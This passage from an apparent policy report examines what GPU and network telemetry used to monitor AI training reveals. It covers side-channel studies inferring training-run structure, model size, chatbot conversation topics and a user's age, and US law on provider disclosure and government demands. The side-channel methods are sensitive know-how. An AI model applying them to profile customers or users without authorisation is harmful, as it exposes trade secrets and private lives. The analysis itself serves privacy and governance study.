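Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a provider could strengthen their monitor by also measuring traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between the GPUs in a server. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found that this traffic can reveal what a customer is running. Some NVLink counters include traffic from other users of the same link. A spy who cannot read the counters can time their own transfers over the link, because other users' traffic delays them.

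Zhang and colleagues recorded 18 programs 50 times each, on a server with eight older Nvidia P100 GPUs and on Google Cloud machines with V100 GPUs. Eight of the programs were molecular simulations, and ten were small neural networks learning to recognize handwritten digits. On two Google Cloud GPUs, the best classifier had an F1 score of 97.8%. F1 combines the share of the classifier's answers that were right with the share of cases it found. The best score fell to 85% with eight GPUs, and to 73% when the spy used only delays. The researchers left finer details, such as the settings of individual layers, to future work.

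The researchers also found a leak between virtual machines. They rented a Google Cloud machine with four V100 GPUs and created two virtual machines inside it, each with two GPUs. One ran Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw cartoon characters. A spy in the other read the counters on an unused NVLink connection between the two pairs of GPUs and identified which of 50 characters Blender was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%. Blender sent no traffic over that connection, but the counters still showed a related pattern.

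This result undermines the assumption that separate virtual machines keep customers' activity private, but it does not show that a spy could identify an AI model in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not test neural networks across virtual machines, and they controlled both machines instead of sharing a server with a stranger. They also did not test NVSwitch, which connects the GPUs in most current AI servers. Since 2019, Nvidia has offered a driver update that restricts the counters, but cloud customers can often install an older driver.

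Limiting how often the counters could be read gave only partial protection. At one reading a second, the classifier in the character test still had an F1 score above 40%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

### A thousand-GPU training run seen from the network

The best evidence about large training runs comes from researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wanted to find out why customers' training jobs slowed down. Customers usually kept their settings private, so engineers knew which machines a customer rented but not which of them worked on the same job or how the customer had divided the model. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cloud provider could work out much of this from its network switches. The switches recorded when each transfer started, how long it took, its size, and which machines sent and received it.

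The software first groups GPUs into jobs by which ones exchange data, since GPUs do so only with others in the same job. Tensor-parallel traffic stays inside a server, where the switches cannot record it, so the software merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. In a test on 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 training jobs from one minute of records, and the engineers confirmed the result with the users.

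Next, the software examines each pair of GPUs that communicate. Pipeline parallelism produces messages of constant size within a training step, while data parallelism produces large transfers of varying size at the end of the step. The software corrects mistakes using the rule that if GPUs A and B hold copies of the same part of a model, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair correctly from one minute of records.

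Finally, the software uses the transfers at the end of each step to reconstruct when every GPU was calculating and when it was communicating. For one job on 1,024 GPUs, Jiang and colleagues compared this timeline with measurements from a profiler inside the job. The error was within 0.3%.

The researchers' software has been running on a production platform since October 2024, but they tested it only on internal users' jobs because they could not see outside customers' settings to check the results. Accuracy might be lower for an unusual model design or for a customer who tries to disguise the traffic.

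In Jiang and colleagues' work, the provider learned settings that customers had chosen to withhold, though the purpose was benign and many customers would be glad to have a slow job fixed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can detect training without traffic between servers. But a provider that used this traffic to tell a customer's runs apart would be collecting the data that reveals how the customer trains its models.

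### Detection and exposure on the same recordings

No published study seems to have measured both how well training can be detected from a set of recordings and how much those recordings reveal about the model. Zhang and colleagues come close, since their 18 programs include neural networks and other work, but they report only how well they identified each program. Designers therefore cannot yet say how much less of a customer's model they would expose by giving up a few points of detection accuracy.

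Rahman and Tajdari's data would suit such a test. Their inference runs alone include Qwen models of several sizes, Mistral, DeepSeek and others. Researchers could keep the same features but train the classifier to identify the model instead of detecting training. If the classifier failed, the claim that the telemetry is content-agnostic would be much stronger. If it succeeded, they could remove features one at a time to see which ones help identify the model but don't help detect training.

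Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives mixed evidence about how much these signals reveal about a customer's model. Its second stage leaves out absolute levels of power and memory, which probably removes some clues to the model's size, although the provider would still have collected them. But they say the classifier learned to recognize traffic typical of fully sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic directly, so the classifier would have to infer it from what they do measure. If their explanation is right, the classifier already relies partly on how the customer divides its model across GPUs.

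### What months of records could reveal

A provider or regulator with months of readings from a cluster that trains large models could probably find the start and end of a run easily. Power would rise on thousands of chips at once, stay high for weeks and then fall. A crash would look like a sudden drop in power on all the chips, followed by memory filling up again. If the traffic pattern changed after a restart, the observer might guess that the developer had switched to a different model or reorganized the old one.

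An observer could also estimate the model's size from network traffic. In ordinary data parallelism, each GPU sends roughly twice its share of the gradients, the calculated changes to the weights, at every step. The model therefore has about *B* ÷ (2*g*) × *p* × *t* weights, where *B* is the number of gradient bytes each GPU sends per step, *g* is the number of bytes per gradient, *p* is the number of pipeline stages and *t* is the number of GPUs that split each layer. With 4.4 gigabytes sent, two bytes per gradient, eight stages and eight GPUs per layer, the estimate is about 70 billion weights.

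The switches cannot measure *t* or *g*, so the observer would have to guess them. Guessing that *g* is four when it is two would halve the estimate. Other ways of dividing the weights need different formulas, and a model that uses only some of its weights for each token would complicate the calculation. Even so, an estimate within a factor of two or three seems realistic.

The observer could then estimate how much data the developer used without seeing any of the text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the number of tokens is roughly the total computation divided by six times the number of weights. For a 70-billion-weight model and 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, that gives 7 to 12 trillion tokens, if all the computation went into one run.

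| Inference | Main readings | Evidence | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs in a run | Network traffic | Demonstrated on 2,880 GPUs (Jiang and colleagues) | Moderate |
| Length of a run | Power, chip activity | Plausible | Moderate |
| Crashes and restarts | Power, memory use | Plausible | Moderate |
| Duration of each training step | Network traffic | Demonstrated on one 1,024-GPU job (Jiang and colleagues) | Moderate to high |
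| Data and pipeline parallelism | Network traffic | Demonstrated on five 1,024-GPU jobs (Jiang and colleagues) | Moderate to high |
| Tensor parallelism | NVLink traffic | Plausible | Moderate |
| Which known design is in use | GPU counters | Demonstrated for small models (Tang and colleagues; Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Low if the design is public |
| Approximate size of a new model | Network traffic, memory use | Plausible | High |
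| Amount of training data | Model size, total computation | Plausible | High |

Researchers have mostly inferred details that a competitor would not value most. Developers sometimes publish cluster size and run length themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took 54 days to train on 16,384 GPUs. How a developer divides its model and how fast each step runs are more useful to a competitor, because they show how efficiently the developer uses its chips. A rival with similar hardware could copy the arrangement without repeating the trial and error.

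The size of the model and the amount of training data would probably be the most valuable details to a competitor. Developers run many smaller experiments to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data, and a competitor that learned the final choice would get much of the benefit without running them. It would still lack the weights, the data and most details of the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that varying inputs, mixed numerical precision and hardware scheduling add noise to side-channel measurements. An observer could average out some of that noise with months of readings, but still couldn't distinguish between two designs that produce the same average.

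## What monitoring records reveal about businesses and people

A provider can learn about a customer's business from readings too coarse to reveal anything about the customer's models. How many chip-hours a company uses, and when, depends on how many people use its products and what it is preparing to release. If the customer is one person or a very small firm, the same readings also show what individual people do.

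### Usage and the state of a business

Suppose a company rents chips from a cloud provider, using some to run a chatbot and others to train its next model. Inference rises when the chatbot's users are awake and falls when they sleep, so the provider can guess which time zones they live in. If the daily peak shrinks for several weeks, the product may be losing users, although the company's engineers may have made the software more efficient. Before a launch, the company finishes a long training run, tests the new model and reserves extra chips for inference. The provider could notice all this weeks before the public hears about the model.

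A company's cloud bills can hint at when it releases products. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, the technology writer Ed Zitron published Anthropic's monthly AWS bills from January 2024 to September 2025, which unnamed sources had leaked to him. The bills rose almost tenfold, from $52.9 million to $518.9 million. The four largest increases in 2025 were in March, May, August and September, and each coincided with or shortly followed the release of a new Claude model.

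An observer who had only these totals would still make mistakes. The bill for February 2025 was lower than January's only because February is shorter, and spending per day rose by about 6%. In October 2024 the bill jumped by 33%, and more than half of the increase disappeared in November. Zitron does not connect that jump with any event. He attributes the increase in May 2025 to the final training of two new models and the one in September mostly to heavy use by subscribers. These are guesses, because a monthly total does not separate training from inference.

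Workload classification would distinguish a customer's different types of workload, hour by hour. A regulator might want to know only whether a large training run is under way, but a competitor could use the same information to predict a launch, and an investor could trade on it.

Microsoft already makes part of this distinction in its records of OpenAI's spending. Citing leaked documents, Zitron reports in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends on Inference and Its Revenue Share* that OpenAI spent $547 million on inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in the first quarter of 2024 and $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A rival could tell from these figures that OpenAI's inference use was growing very quickly.

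Zitron had much less success estimating OpenAI's revenue from the same documents. OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and the documents show payments of $493.8 million for 2024, so he calculated revenue of at least $2.47 billion. *OpenAI's 2025 Financial Leak Shows $34B in Spending Against $13B Revenue*, Alegre's summary of accounts that leaked later, gives $3.7 billion for that year. The Decoder explains that Microsoft also paid OpenAI some money back, and the documents recorded only the difference. Someone who knows a customer's usage but not its contracts could make similar errors, and a competitor or regulator might act on them.

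### Renting from a competitor

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which describes a broader arrangement covering capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

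SpaceX owns the site, so it could tell from the site's power use and network traffic when Anthropic's demand rose and how much spare capacity Anthropic had. This would be useful in a negotiation, because a customer whose chips are always busy would struggle to move elsewhere in 90 days. Neither Axios nor Willison reports that SpaceX has used such readings, and the contract may forbid it. Anthropic also depends on Google, another rival, and has committed $200 billion to Google's cloud and chips, according to The Information.

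Online retail offers a precedent for this concern. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells products there itself. In 2020, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Amazon was using non-public data about those sellers, such as their orders and revenues, to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it made a binding commitment to stop using the data this way, and the Commission closed the case without ruling that Amazon had broken the law. The case did not involve AWS, whose terms already bar it from using a customer's individual usage data to compete with that customer. Still, the case shows that regulators may consider data such as orders and revenues valuable to a competitor even when it contains none of the customer's designs.

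Companies that use hosted models have similar concerns about usage metadata. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the contracts of C Spire, a telecommunications company, bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training models on its data but allow both to collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this data includes which applications the models connect to, which could reveal what work the company is automating. OpenAI says it uses metadata only to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymizes what it collects.

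### Energy figures as trade secrets

Data-center operators have argued that even the energy use of a whole building is commercially sensitive. Under EU rules adopted in 2024, operators must report energy use, water use and other figures for data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (Landmark Chambers). The European Commission originally planned to publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked it to classify all information about individual data centers as confidential, so that nobody could obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that the Commission adopted the article they proposed almost word for word.

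Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could violate EU transparency rules, including obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argues that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to remove the article. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission worries that operators would stop reporting if it published their individual figures. Only 36% of eligible data centers have reported so far, even with the promise of confidentiality.

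The case for keeping a building's total energy use secret is weak when many customers share the building, because the total reveals little about any one of them. The case is stronger when a single customer rents the whole site, as at Colossus 1. Even then, no one could tell from a yearly total when a training run took place. If such a site ran at half power for a month, its yearly total would fall by about 4%.

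Monitoring for AI governance would use readings from individual chips, which are far more detailed than a building's yearly energy use. The industry currently treats these readings as non-confidential, but a company that considers the yearly figure a trade secret can hardly deny that chip readings could be one too. The EU article mentions only the commercial interests of data center operators and owners, so it offers no model for protecting customers.

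### When a reading is about a person

A power reading contains no name, but the provider knows which account rented the server. Data-protection law has its own tests for what counts as personal data. In practice, whether a reading identifies someone depends largely on how many people could have produced it and what else its holder knows.

Although readings from a cluster that serves millions of chatbot users do not describe any one of them, readings from a GPU rented by one researcher are close to a daily record of her work. Over a year, they might show that she never starts a job between Friday evening and Saturday evening, which could suggest her religion, or that she stopped for two months, which could suggest illness or parental leave. In a two-person firm, the readings may show when each person works, and a long decline in usage may be a clue to their income.

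Deleting a developer's name from a monitoring record might not protect her identity. If she publishes updates to her code, someone could match the timestamps on those updates with the times of jobs in an anonymous log. An IP address may also help identify her. One from a home connection can point to a single household, but hundreds of employees may share a large office's address.

Network records also cover people who have never dealt with the provider. If a clinic runs an addiction-counseling chatbot on a rented server, the provider's equipment handles the IP address of everyone who connects to it. A log showing that one address connected every night would be sensitive even if the provider could not read the messages.

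### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

Most chatbots send their answers in small pieces as the model generates them. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text of each piece but not its length, because encryption lengthens each piece by a fixed amount. Anyone who can watch the connection can therefore see the size and timing of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work in which Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of chatbots' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

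In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They used a language model to produce 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested whether they could recognize the other 20.

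The researchers measured success with a score that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering) and recall (the share of money-laundering conversations that were flagged). A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, on Amazon's Nova Lite.

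Very few conversations in real traffic concern any particular topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix of 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimate that an observer could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is fragile, because for several of those models the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce that drop, so "100%" may mean only that the classifier made no mistakes on a fairly small sample. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative interpretation.

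After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, this reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical with current methods, but warn that better methods could change this.

In a follow-up study of broader kinds of activity, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models on their own server and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. The prompts fell into six categories, such as summarizing, writing code and mathematical reasoning. A classifier that used the sizes and timing of the response packets identified the category of an unfamiliar prompt 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives a higher average of 76.7%.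 Accuracy might be lower on the variety of prompts people really write, because the study used only 60 different ones.

The researchers also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The teams performed ten types of task, including bargaining, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the type about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 67% to 78% from one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organized. An observer might learn that a company is analyzing contracts without reading any of them. In the experiment, however, the observer knew the ten possible tasks in advance and could tell exactly where each one started and ended, which would be harder on a busy network.

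These results are relevant to what a provider should record. When a customer runs its own chatbot on rented servers, the encrypted traffic crosses the provider's network, so the provider could record the same sizes and times as an eavesdropper. Billing requires only total volumes, which reveal much less. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave their classifier only the volume of each response, its accuracy in identifying the prompt category fell to 37%.

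### Inferring a user's age from power readings

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tried to infer information about a chatbot's user from a GPU's power draw. Some recent models compress earlier conversation into a set of numbers that they use when processing later messages. The model in this experiment does this, and it also uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token. The compressed conversation can affect which experts the model uses, so the same request may take slightly longer for one user than for another, and the GPU's power draw stays high for longer.

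The researchers ran a chatbot service on one partition of an Nvidia A100. They used an ordinary user account on the same machine to repeatedly send the service harmless requests that continued a user's session, and to read the power draw of the whole GPU. The account had no access to the user's earlier messages or the model's answers. Age estimates based on the power readings were off by an average of 9.6 years for 60 synthetic users, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. The average error was 7.8 years in a more controlled version of the experiment.

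The attack was only slightly better than guessing, even though the attacker had permission to add requests to the user's session, could compare it with sessions whose contents were known, and spent more than five minutes on each user. A provider that only logged power would lack those comparisons, and on a busy server the effects of many users' requests would overlap. Still, Fu and colleagues show that a power reading can carry information about a person as well as a machine. They recommend that cloud operators treat the power draw of a shared GPU as customer data.

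### What each observer could learn

An outsider on the network, another customer, the provider and a government each have access to different information, and researchers have studied some of these observers much more than others.

| Observer | What it could use | Who tested it | What the test inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the network | Sizes and times of encrypted packets, IP addresses | McDonald and Bar Or; Pouryousef and colleagues | Topic or type of conversation, type of agent task |
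| Another user of the same hardware | Shared power sensors and traffic counters | Fu and colleagues; Chaudhuri and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | A user's approximate age, which known model or program was running |
| Compute provider | Telemetry, network records, bills and account details | Jiang and colleagues | How customers divided their training runs |
| Government | Records it can obtain from providers, network operators and others | None of these studies | Not tested |

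The provider can learn more than an outsider or another customer because it can combine all its records. It could connect a change in network traffic with a job, the job with an account, and the account with a name and a payment card. Jiang and colleagues tested only what a provider could learn about training runs, so their results are little evidence of how much it could learn about people.

A government that can obtain records from several companies could learn more by combining them. It might ask an internet provider who was using an IP address at a certain time, and ask cloud companies which servers that address contacted. McDonald and Bar Or include government agencies among the possible eavesdroppers, but their experiment used only network traffic. Combining records would also make a classifier's mistakes more serious, because the government could attach a name to each flagged conversation.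 At the projected precision of 10.5%, about nine in ten of the conversations flagged as being about money laundering would be about something else.

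## What the law allows providers to collect and governments to demand

The law distinguishes between a provider observing its own machines, voluntarily sharing its records, and being compelled by a government to hand them over. In the United States, a provider may observe a great deal but has much less freedom to share records voluntarily with a US agency. An agency generally needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to compel disclosure. European law also restricts the collection of data about people.

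### Observing the provider's own machines

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986 is the main US statute on data that service providers hold for their customers. It makes unauthorized access to stored communications a crime but exempts conduct that the provider authorizes. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, restricts governments but not private companies. Neither law prevents a provider from reading power counters to maintain its servers. A provider's contracts with its customers usually restrict it more than either law does.

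Network records need more care because the federal pen register law generally requires a court order to record where communications come from and where they go. The law has exceptions for operating a service, protecting the provider's property and protecting users from abuse. Recording traffic to find a fault or stop an attack easily fits these exceptions. They fit less well when a provider records traffic only so that a regulator can classify customers' workloads, and the provider would then be safer with the customers' consent.

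A law that required monitoring could also make the provider an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railroads to give workers some alcohol and drug tests and permitted them to give others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. It upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure. If a statute required cloud providers to classify workloads and report the results, courts would probably also have to decide whether the monitoring was a government search and whether it was reasonable.

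Congress requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about but does not require them to look for it, and courts have generally treated providers' searches as private searches. Congress could write a similar law for AI training, but a provider that chose not to classify workloads would have little to report.

### Volunteering records

The Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which it calls remote computing services. A company that rents GPUs to anyone who can pay fits this definition well. A company that leases a whole data center to one developer under a negotiated contract, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, may not be offering that service to the public, so it is less clear that it fits.

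The law treats customers' content differently from records about them. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) bars a remote computing service from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone, with some exceptions. These contents include what a customer sends to the service and what the service's computers create by processing it. A model's weights would seem to be protected if the customer uploaded the training data, although the statute is much older than this use of it.

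For records other than content, which would include telemetry linked to an account, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) bans disclosure only to a "governmental entity", defined as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. The SCA therefore doesn't stop a provider from giving a customer's usage records to a private auditor, a foreign government or the customer's competitor. Customers have to rely on contracts, trade-secret law and other privacy laws for protection against these disclosures.

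A provider may still volunteer records to a US agency in a few situations, such as when the customer consents. It can disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which should cover many cases of stolen computing time. It can also disclose records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. An AI system attacking a hospital's computers from rented servers might meet that test. Passing a computing threshold during a training run would not be enough by itself.

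These exceptions limit what a provider's terms can achieve. Google Cloud, for example, reserves the right to share usage data to protect the public from harm as the law requires or permits. For disclosures to US agencies, the SCA largely determines what the law permits.

Monitoring content could weaken a customer's protection under the SCA. The ban on disclosing content applies to a remote computing service only if it holds the content solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. In a 2024 ruling on a murder defendant's request for social media account records, the California Court of Appeal concluded that Snap and Meta fell outside the SCA's limits on disclosure because their business models involve using customers' data for their own purposes.

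Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argue that the decision upsets a decades-old understanding of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and two other organizations asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. If other courts adopted the appeal court's reasoning, a cloud provider that gave itself broad rights to read customers' prompts or code might be free to disclose them. Terms that permit automated scanning should therefore narrowly limit its purpose.

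### Compelling disclosure

A US agency can use legal process to obtain data that a provider is otherwise barred from disclosing, and the type of process it needs depends on the data. A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber information, including a customer's name, address, means of payment and session times. A grand jury can issue the subpoena, as can an agency authorized by statute.

Power readings and chip activity are not listed as basic subscriber information, so an agency would probably need a court order or a warrant to obtain them. To get the order, the agency must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator that only wants to check whether developers report their training runs accurately has no criminal investigation to cite.

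*18 U.S.C. § 2703 Required Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* lets an agency use a warrant to obtain the content of a customer's communications without notifying the customer. In some cases, the agency can instead use a subpoena or court order if it gives notice. But a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails, and large providers now generally insist on a warrant for any content.

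| Data | May the provider volunteer it to a US agency? | What a US agency usually needs to compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, session times | Only under an exception | Subpoena |
| Telemetry linked to an account | Only under an exception | Probably a court order or warrant |
| Code, weights, data, prompts | Only under an exception | Warrant |

Intelligence agencies have other powers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties organization, notes that the government can use a national security letter to demand subscriber information relevant to an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can issue such a letter without a judge's approval. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* describes two other laws. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US companies must hand over data they control even if they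 store it abroad, and a court can forbid them to tell the customer. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can also compel a provider to give technical assistance.

The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to break encryption when it lacks the keys. A provider also cannot hand over telemetry that it never collected or has already deleted. Requiring providers to retain detailed telemetry would therefore increase what governments could later demand, even if the requirement were intended only for a narrow use.

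### Would a routine reporting duty break the law?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argue that this part of the proposal appears to conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Salgado formerly directed law enforcement and information security at Google, and Litt was general counsel to the US Director of National Intelligence.

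Under the proposal, a provider would have had 15 days after learning of such a training run to report the customer's identity, address, means of payment and contact details, and information about the run. That information would have included the computing power the customer expected to use, when the run would start and end, the underlying model, and the customer's security practices (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

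Salgado and Litt compare the services covered by the proposed regulation, those providing "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", with those covered by the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which provide "computer storage or processing services". Many of the same companies fall under both. The SCA forbids them to give customer records to the government without legal process or an exception, but the regulation would have required them to hand over records whenever its reporting conditions were met. Because a regulation cannot override a statute, a provider that complied with it would have violated the SCA.

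The Commerce Department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in a declared emergency. Salgado and Litt reply that the SCA is later and more specific, and courts usually give a later, specific statute priority over an earlier, general one. Congress could have added an exception to the SCA for presidential emergencies, but it did not. CDT makes the same argument and adds that the SCA's own emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which renting servers to foreigners does not normally create.

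The government's best answer under existing law is probably that IEEPA expressly lets the president require people to keep records and submit reports about the transactions it covers. A court could read this as the more specific provision on foreign transactions. But the SCA sets detailed rules for when a government may see customers' records and lists the exceptions, so Salgado and Litt seem to have the stronger case on the rule as the Commerce Department drafted it. The executive order behind the AI reporting provision is no longer in force, but the same conflict would arise if another agency imposed a similar duty by regulation alone.

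Congress could remove the statutory conflict by requiring these reports and amending the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to permit them, as it did for reports of child sexual abuse material. Congress would also have to decide which customers and records the duty covers. The law would not settle whether the reports violate the Fourth Amendment.

Customer consent would be quicker. A provider's contract could require every customer with a very large cluster to let the provider send specified records to a named agency. This consent would probably be valid for a large developer that has lawyers and several possible providers. The consent would be weaker if the government required all providers to demand it, since a customer could then refuse only by giving up cloud computing. CDT says that the consent exception did not apply to the 2024 proposal, which did not depend on the customer's agreement.

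Developers' own reports avoid the problem most cleanly, because the SCA restricts what providers disclose and a developer may report its own training runs. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which could share selected information with one another. Cloud providers would confirm that a developer had reported but would not routinely report sensitive details. Giving that confirmation to a US agency would still disclose a record about a customer, so the developer should consent to the confirmation when it files its report.

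The SCA argument does not apply to record-keeping. CDT accepts that the government could require providers to collect and keep identity records without violating the SCA, but it objects to the amount of data and the two-year retention period. The SCA also would not clearly prevent a provider from publishing totals that aren't tied to a particular customer, such as how many clusters above a certain size it rents out.

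### The Fourth Amendment and records that others hold

Even if Congress amended the SCA, the Constitution would still limit what the government could take. But for decades the government has relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank's copies of checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the telephone numbers a person had dialed in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A cloud provider's billing records look much like these bank and telephone records.

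In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to records of which cell towers a phone had used. Investigators had obtained at least seven days of a robbery suspect's location records with an SCA order, which requires less evidence than a warrant. The Court held that this was a search and generally required a warrant. It reasoned mainly that the records revealed far more than checks or dialed numbers did, and that people do not truly choose to share their location, because a phone is part of normal life and creates the records automatically. The government can therefore follow the SCA and still violate the Constitution. McCutcheon (2024) argues that some of the SCA's provisions are unconstitutional.

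In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the bank. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine, and finally the names of three. The Court held that the police had conducted a search, even though they saw only two hours of movements and the users had turned on Google's location service themselves.

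Six justices agreed that there had been a search. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent the case back to the appeals court. The appeals court can also consider whether the prosecution may use the evidence even if the search was unlawful, on the ground that the police relied on the warrant in good faith. The Supreme Court issued its formal judgment on July 31, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United States*.

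The reasoning in *Chatrie* supports cloud customers' privacy claims most strongly for content. The Court compared Google's location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. A researcher's unpublished code or a person's conversations with a chatbot fit that description well. Telemetry fits it less well because the provider's equipment produces it for the provider's purposes. But phone companies also produced the records in *Carpenter* for their own use, so this difference cannot settle whether telemetry is protected.

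A researcher who rents a single GPU could reasonably argue that a long record of its telemetry reveals more about her life than a bank statement. The government would reply that renting a GPU is a business choice, not an ordinary part of using a phone. The Supreme Court has not resolved this. Writing separately in *Chatrie*, Justice Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for information that people share through smartphone apps. He would ask instead whether the records are the person's own "papers" or "effects". That test would probably protect a customer's model weights more than it would protect the provider's power readings.

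The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, and agencies have long been able to demand relevant business records from them. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* presents *Chatrie* as giving businesses stronger grounds to resist broad demands, which may be right where the records also reveal the activities of individuals. *Chatrie* alone probably would not protect information about the length of a frontier developer's training runs.

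*Chatrie* also matters for requests that begin with a pattern instead of a suspect. An agency might ask a provider for every account whose power readings in June looked like a large training run, then for more data on some of those accounts, and finally for names. In her concurrence, Justice Jackson criticized the Virginia warrant because it let officers choose whose data to examine further without stating criteria or returning to a judge. A monitoring scheme could avoid this weakness by stating in advance what evidence justifies each step from anonymous readings to a named customer.

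### Power and heat readings

Courts have considered whether the government may infer what is happening inside a building from its heat or electricity use. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a man's house from the street because they suspected he was growing cannabis under hot lamps. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the agents had used technology not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home, even though the imager showed only rough patterns of heat and no intimate activity.

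In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a city-owned utility conducted a search when it used electricity meters to record each home's consumption every 15 minutes. Appliances have distinctive patterns of electricity use, so the data could reveal when people were home and what they were doing. The court rejected the city's third-party argument, partly because people do not accept constant monitoring merely by having electricity at home.

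The city still won, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility collected the data to run and modernize the electricity grid, not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reads GPU counters once a second, or 900 times in each of Naperville's 15-minute intervals, and under governance proposals, providers would report suspicious results to a government. *Naperville* therefore does not amount to approval of such a system.

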